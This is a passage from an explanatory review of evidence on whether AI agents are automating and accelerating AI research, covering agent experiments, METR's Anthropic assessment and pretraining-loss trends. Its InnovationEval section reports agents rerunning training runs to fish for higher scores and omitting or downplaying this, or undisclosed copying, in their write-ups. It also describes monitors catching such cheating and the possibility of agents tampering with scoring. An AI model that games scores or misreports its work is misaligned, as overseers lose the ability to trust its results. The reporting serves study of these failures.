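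More recent agents have done better on this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The resulting methods worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because each person had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from one of the human ideas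 than when they chose their own direction.

In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

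Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI building its successor, but it covers a small part of the job. Opus 4.8 already existed and had received some safety training, people had chosen the ten behaviours and how to score them, and Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. The similar scores cover only those ten behaviours, so they don't show that the two versions were equally safe in general. Even so, the result weakens the case that agents' discoveries are useful only on toy models.

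### Projects that need a new idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can make the kind of discovery that human researchers publish. The test used a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method.

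On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new techniques at length without making clear that the techniques had little effect or that much of the thinking behind them was old. A laboratory that relied on agents like these would need somebody to check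 every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

Owen and Bye then looked at cases where a model already had the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while the evaluation was under way, and both had apparently memorized details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results and claimed something else as its main innovation. In a separate run, Fable 5 had the full text of the paper. None of them matched the original result. These models had trouble making even a known idea work, so coming up with the idea can't have been the only obstacle.

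InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and a successful one. Most research projects don't produce anything as good as SDPO, so a typical human team with the same budget might well have failed too. Fable 5 may also have been handicapped, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The limits evidently didn't prevent it from winning Prime Intellect's contest, but Anthropic may have a version that would do better on InnovationEval.

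Kirgis and colleagues removed another source of help, the automatic score. They took research questions from two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked some of the original authors to review the agents' papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra money for computing. They did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

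Both reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own first approaches. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the ambitious ones within hours, and then spent days documenting how the remaining ones failed. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

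A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the failures weren't limited to one model. The sample is still tiny. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers released their materials so that others could check the verdicts.

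Larger studies from November 2026 had broadly similar results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents, most running on Claude, do research on language models for twelve weeks. People supplied the topics and budgets. The agents reliably found errors when they ran one another's code, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, which is better behaviour than Owen and Bye saw. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a new benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had twelve hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target.

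### Why agents do so well on some projects and so badly on others

An agent can make up for poor judgement with many attempts, provided a score quickly shows which ones worked. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only half an hour of training to test a method and could try well over a hundred, so most of the methods could be bad ideas without doing much harm. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score. They had to judge for themselves whether a hypothesis deserved a better experiment, and they usually decided too early.

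A quick score isn't enough by itself, because agents also had one in InnovationEval and METR's speedrun study. In both, people had already made the more obvious improvements, and the agents had to find something the existing methods lacked. In Prime Intellect's contest and Anthropic's coding exercise, familiar techniques could still produce large gains. The weak-to-strong project is in between. Its agents came up with unusual methods, but the best human score was only 0.23, which left a lot of room for improvement.

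People set the goal in every one of these tests, even those in which agents designed all the experiments. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an attempt to have agents choose their own questions and carry them through to finished papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and judged that they might suit a workshop but not a main conference. No one compared those reviews with human decisions, so the papers could be better or worse than the reviews suggest.

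How much this matters for full automation depends on how often AI progress requires new ideas or well-chosen questions. Anthropic argues that it rarely does, because ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, agents that are good only at improving a score could do most of the work on the next model. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is of this kind.

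Even by Anthropic's account, someone has to decide what the score should measure and notice when an agent has cheated. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in safety research as agents take over the experiments. The checking might also become automatic. Chen and colleagues used Claude to monitor 1,601 attempts by their agents, and it caught cheating in 2.4% of them. In most of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or hide its failed runs.

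## Has AI made progress at Anthropic faster?

An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still speed up a laboratory's work when people direct it. If so, the laboratory's models should be improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at whether this is happening. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

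### What METR saw

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a fuller list of the material, which includes Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, forecasts for a future model, and measures of the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

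Some of the data concerned models that Anthropic had not released. A laboratory uses new models internally before releasing them, and it never releases some of them, so public releases give a late and incomplete picture of its progress. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the date it became available to most employees. METR did not ask to try these models itself, so it depended on the scores Anthropic supplied.

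METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up and regulators might not, so it is hard to say which answer the company would have preferred.

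METR said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), added that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

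### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The estimate that METR was able to publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes combine many benchmarks into a single score, because any one benchmark is informative only for a while. Early models fail nearly every question on it and later models answer nearly all of them correctly, and in both cases the scores show little about which model is better.

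Epoch AI's solution comes from the design of school exams, where different pupils may sit different papers. The method, called item response theory, estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the papers together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a version with two numbers for each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

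Once every model has a score, the acceleration factor is the slope of the recent trend divided by the slope of the earlier one. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, and put the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier slope about 15. In METR's comparison, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

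The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

An example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the best models took a year to go from 50% to 90% on a benchmark, then six months to go from 90% to 98%. The formula above implicitly assumes that question difficulty follows a logistic distribution, and it implies that capability grew 1.5 times as fast in the later period. If difficulty instead follows a normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard questions, the same scores imply that capability grew only 1.2 times as fast. The problem gets worse as models approach perfect scores, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly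 saturated.

METR's estimate also fell, to 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Because the method estimates capability and difficulty together, adding other companies' models can change the scores of Anthropic's models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration and put the true figure nearer 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading and 1.9 the better estimate.

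Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises almost the opposite worry. It suggests that Anthropic may optimize most heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores on its own index. Both could be true, since a company can neglect public benchmarks while optimizing for its own. But if Anthropic did this more over time, some of the 1.9 would reflect models getting better at Anthropic's tests specifically.

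### One jump or a lasting change

Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, which makes the trend harder to interpret. It appeared to belong to a new, larger class of model, so Forecasting AI Futures suggested that the jump might be temporary and that progress might slow again once computing power was back on trend. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

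The unreleased models make a single jump harder to believe as the explanation. After a single jump, later models should have improved at the old rate, but the newest internal models kept improving quickly. According to Mowshowitz, including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

Progress may have jumped and then continued at a faster pace. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. The later slope is 1.69 times the old one if Mythos took ten weeks to affect research. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but adds that the error bars are so big that the whole pattern could be noise. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points,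 so dprkay thinks they are versions of the same models. If so, they provide less independent evidence than two separate models would.

METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. Most of the team agreed. According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

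The conclusion applies to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, which METR calls well-specified. Agents working alone have also done best on these tasks, so a doubling here could coexist with much slower progress at choosing research questions. METR does not know how far the gains extend to messier work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

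The most obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic began to use much more computing power for training. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing during the earlier period, so it could explain a steeper trend only if its growth sped up. METR could check this in Anthropic's internal records, whereas Forecasting AI Futures had found no reliable compute estimates for the company's recent models. dprkay, working from the public version, was still unsure whether METR had also ruled out a jump from one unusually large model.

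Anthropic could also have sped up its progress by increasing experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, without training larger models. It had the money to do so. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI. Anthropic could have moved computing power from safety work to capabilities as well. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

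Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counted two mentions of hiring among the eleven researchers METR quoted. A third researcher favoured an explanation that appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

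METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This fits with the agents becoming much more capable in between. It also means that the 80% describes the pace in October, not the whole year's extra progress.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The median answer in Anthropic's March survey had been about four times. Some of the rise may be real, but the two polls used different methods, and a few very high answers can raise an average without affecting a median. A twelvefold gain in individual speed is also consistent with models improving only twice as fast, because faster researchers still have to wait for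 experiments and training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of model improvement would require labour uplift of roughly ten times.

METR's two estimates together give a rough idea of whether Anthropic has reached Bostrom's crossover, where AI's own work drives most further improvement. Let r be the acceleration factor and a the fraction of the acceleration that AI causes. If AI's contribution simply adds to everyone else's, then

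AI's share of current progress = a(r − 1) / r

| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without AI, if a is 80% | AI's share of current progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% |

AI could cause most of the acceleration at Anthropic without causing most of the progress. At METR's central estimates, Anthropic would lose about 40% of its current pace without AI, but would still improve its models slightly faster than before October 2025. AI would account for more than half of the current pace only if that pace were more than about 2.7 times the old one, which is within the range METR considers possible. If the pace had doubled and AI had caused only half of the increase, AI would account for a quarter of the current pace.

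These shares are only a rough guide. AI already gave some help in the earlier period, so its true share is a little higher. People and AI also depend on each other, so without the people, Anthropic would probably lose much more than 60% of its progress. METR understands that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

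METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Chan and Huamani mention computing power and data as the kinds of bottleneck METR had in mind. The finding deserves some weight because METR had seen internal forecasts, but a company may not notice a bottleneck until it reaches it. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck only after Claude was writing most of the code.

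### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The AECI results are the easiest part to check, because outsiders can refit the published graph and argue over the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. METR's broader judgement that progress has doubled rests partly on evidence outsiders cannot see, and the attribution to AI relies on such evidence even more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and read only the public version, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing AI is now the main cause. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than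 would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, at least some of what Anthropic has learned would work at its rivals, and its advantage depends partly on keeping it secret.

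Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. The 80% is a guess by people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company, so it deserves more weight than other outsiders' guesses, but it is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

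### A late gain from reinforcement learning

AI progress had sped up once before, without much help from coding agents. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning.

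Soon after METR's assessment appeared, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, used this history to propose a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. The 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, which overtook its competitors as its scores began rising about twice as fast, at a nearly constant rate. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also doubled and then stayed roughly constant.

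Nobody credited coding agents with doubling OpenAI's rate of progress, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. According to nostalgebraist, the best models are not now improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if AI assistance had since doubled the whole field's pace again. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, at a different time. Anthropic's models were already improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before the speedups, so they also improved faster afterward, which is how Anthropic caught up. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later.

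This explanation needs only one cause for two similar events. It also draws on Epoch AI's ordinary index, where nostalgebraist says Anthropic's acceleration is visible without any internal models. The acceleration is therefore less likely to be an artefact of Anthropic's own benchmarks. So nostalgebraist agrees with METR that progress sped up, but disputes the reason.

The dates fit the explanation less neatly. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, several months before its pace changed. The explanation could still hold if Anthropic took most of the year to train with reinforcement learning on a large scale, but outsiders don't know whether it did. OpenAI's dates are also a poor fit, since Epoch AI dates the start of the first acceleration to April 2024 and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September. The dates of both changes in pace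 are inexact because there are so few models to go on.

METR largely agrees with nostalgebraist about late 2025, since it also thinks non-AI factors mattered a great deal then. They disagree about what has kept the pace high since. Cotra argues that as the easier ideas run out, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to stay at the faster pace. Hiring alone could not supply that much effort, so AI is a natural candidate. But OpenAI also sustained a faster pace, and for much of that time agents could do little research. If reinforcement learning was responsible, its benefits can evidently last beyond a single jump.

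METR's account also has a problem, because it requires quite a coincidence. If non-AI factors caused most of a doubling in late 2025 but cause only a fifth of one now, their effect must have faded about as fast as AI's grew, leaving a nearly straight line. It seems more likely that the other factors gave a modest boost that has continued, while AI's contribution grew on top of it. In that case the pace should have risen during 2026, as dprkay suspects, and fitting a single straight line hides the rise.

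Unlike nostalgebraist, METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, so it could have noticed a late expansion there. It still judged AI to be the main cause today. The redacted non-AI factor could be something like such an expansion, but outsiders can't tell. The public evidence makes a real acceleration likely, but it gives much less reason to think that AI, rather than reinforcement learning, is the cause.

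Anthropic already has some of the data that would separate the two explanations. A monthly record of the computing power spent on reinforcement learning would show whether it rose sharply just before the pace changed, and when the growth stopped. dprkay guesses that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the faster pace well after that share had levelled off, a late expansion of reinforcement learning would be a poor explanation.

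Pretraining offers a cleaner test because it happens before reinforcement learning. Using more reinforcement learning should not by itself reduce the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given standard, but agents that help researchers find better methods could. A sharp improvement in Anthropic's pretraining efficiency during 2026 would therefore be evidence of AI assistance, or at least of some cause other than reinforcement learning. METR saw measures of pretraining and estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted the estimates. OpenAI has published data on its own pretraining.

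Future scores will also help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic had a late gain from reinforcement learning, its scores should change slope once and then follow a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is responsible, the line should keep getting steeper as agents improve, unless the remaining research gets harder just as quickly. OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily too, and a second acceleration there would be hard to explain as a late gain from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI already had that gain in 2024.

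## Does the speed-up appear beyond one company?

If coding agents are the main reason that Anthropic's models are improving faster, other developers' models should be improving faster too, since their researchers use much the same tools. The best evidence from another company comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the company's pretraining. OpenAI's base models began to improve several times faster in early 2026. But broader measures of capability show no such change at that time, and OpenAI had apparently struggled to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so AI may have had little to do with the speed-up.

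### How fast OpenAI's loss fell

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has not yet had any reinforcement learning, predicts unseen text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next word a probability. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, its loss on that word is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens, which are words or parts of words:

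loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

Pachocki's test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, which the company held out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token.

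| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

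The steeper line is based on few models. OpenAI published figures for 13, and at least five of those (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2) came out before the break. That leaves at most eight, all from a period of about nine months, and the fit excludes the newest, an internal model.

The earlier line has a different problem because loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, about as much as a slope of 0.022 a year produces over the whole period from 2022 to early 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. So OpenAI's loss dropped, stayed nearly level for three years, and then dropped again. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, it fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which would not look remarkable without the flat stretch.

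Part of that flat stretch may not be real. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. The newer scheme has a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, and a long token is usually harder to guess than a short one. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were, which would understate the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the change afterwards.

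The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that recent models may predict code better partly because their developers focused more on code in training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the losses of 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were strongly correlated across code, web text and miscellaneous text. A model that predicted code well usually predicted the other text well too. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than these developers did. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of held-out data.

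### What scaling laws predict

A lasting acceleration of this size would be very surprising, because standard scaling laws predict that loss should fall more and more slowly. These laws have the form

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss and C is the computing power that goes into pretraining. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since text is never fully predictable, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss, L − E, shrinks by the same percentage every year. Suppose a model has 0.40 of removable loss and each year's growth in computing power takes away 10% of what is left. Loss then falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third.

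Better training methods lower loss in much the same way as extra computing power, so researchers often combine the two as "effective compute". For loss to fall seven times faster, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least seven times faster. The growth required depends heavily on how fast effective compute was growing before.

| Earlier growth in effective compute per year | Growth per year needed for loss to fall seven times faster |
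|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17 times |
| 2 times | 128 times |
| 4 times | about 16,000 times |

If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, no plausible amount of help from AI could explain the break. But if it had been growing very slowly, a 17-fold increase would be enough to explain it. A company might achieve that by training on far more chips after a long pause and adopting better methods.

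### Two years of research released at once

gw (2026) proposed roughly that explanation in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used chips it had acquired in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

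gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few increases in scale, especially if they overlapped. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

Independent evidence supports the pause in pretraining compute growth. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the earlier growth and use more than GPT-4.5. A common argument at the time was that even the richest companies needed time to build large enough data centres. So some outsiders predicted a return to scaling before it happened, for reasons that had little to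 do with coding agents.

GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, also weakens the case that AI caused the break. Mowshowitz notes that it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. OpenAI could evidently reach that level by training a larger model, before agents could do much research.

The first models after the break came out in early 2026, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on them in 2025. But its agents' running time did not exceed its researchers' hours until June 2026. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he probably did not think AI had already caused one.

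Agents may have contributed more to the later models. Mowshowitz sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips. At 0.156 a year, loss would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. A steep fall that continued through 2027 would be hard to explain as delayed scaling.

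Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI mainly trained on more chips, and if they lie below it, the company found better methods. Even then, outsiders would not know whether people or agents had found those methods.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. The companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's explanation,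 because a company that never stopped improving its base models would have less catching up to do.

Anthropic's faster progress may be a late gain from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, but reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. If Anthropic's pretraining loss really did fall faster in 2026, something else must have improved as well. AI may have helped researchers find better methods, but a larger training run, such as the one that apparently produced Mythos Preview, would also have lowered the loss.

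### Why loss can break trend when capability does not

Low loss is only part of what makes a model capable. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the ECI but almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. The best ECI scores have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so that gap equals about 16 months of progress. A reasoning model has no opportunity to reason before it answers in a test of next-token prediction.

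Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models came from something other than lower loss. The estimate uses 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. For a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) did not come from lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed models like OpenAI's.

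If the other half comes from lower loss, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should be easy to see in capability scores. But METR found no break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI) in early 2026.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how good their base models are and in how well they use a long answer. Both indexes let a model write at length, so a company can raise its scores by improving either the base model or its use of long answers. The researchers think the balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI.

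Suppose OpenAI's scores rise by 15 points every year, and in 2025 better base models contribute 2 of those points and better use of long answers contributes 13. If the contribution from base models then grows sevenfold to 14 points, the other contribution must fall to 1 for the total to stay at 15. The two compete for the same researchers and chips, so this would be less of a coincidence than if they were unrelated. A company that returned to pretraining after concentrating on reasoning could easily see gains from base models speed up while gains from long answers slowed down.

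METR's explanation therefore fits well with gw's. Together they suggest that OpenAI changed the source of its progress in 2026 without greatly changing the overall pace. METR's researchers present their explanation only as a possibility, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

### Whether the indexes missed an acceleration

The indexes could also have missed a real change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The update includes METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR had earlier found that this horizon doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue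 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially now that METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks.

If the doubling time stays the same, progress on this measure is no faster than before, even though the growth is exponential. A speed-up like the one in OpenAI's loss would appear as a much shorter doubling time.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for bias from METR giving its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. If that happened, their fast times would make those tasks look easier than they are, and METR would underestimate how quickly the horizon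 is growing.

The models were much weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So even the steady trend may not extend to work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly check the answer.

### An earlier acceleration that several measures share

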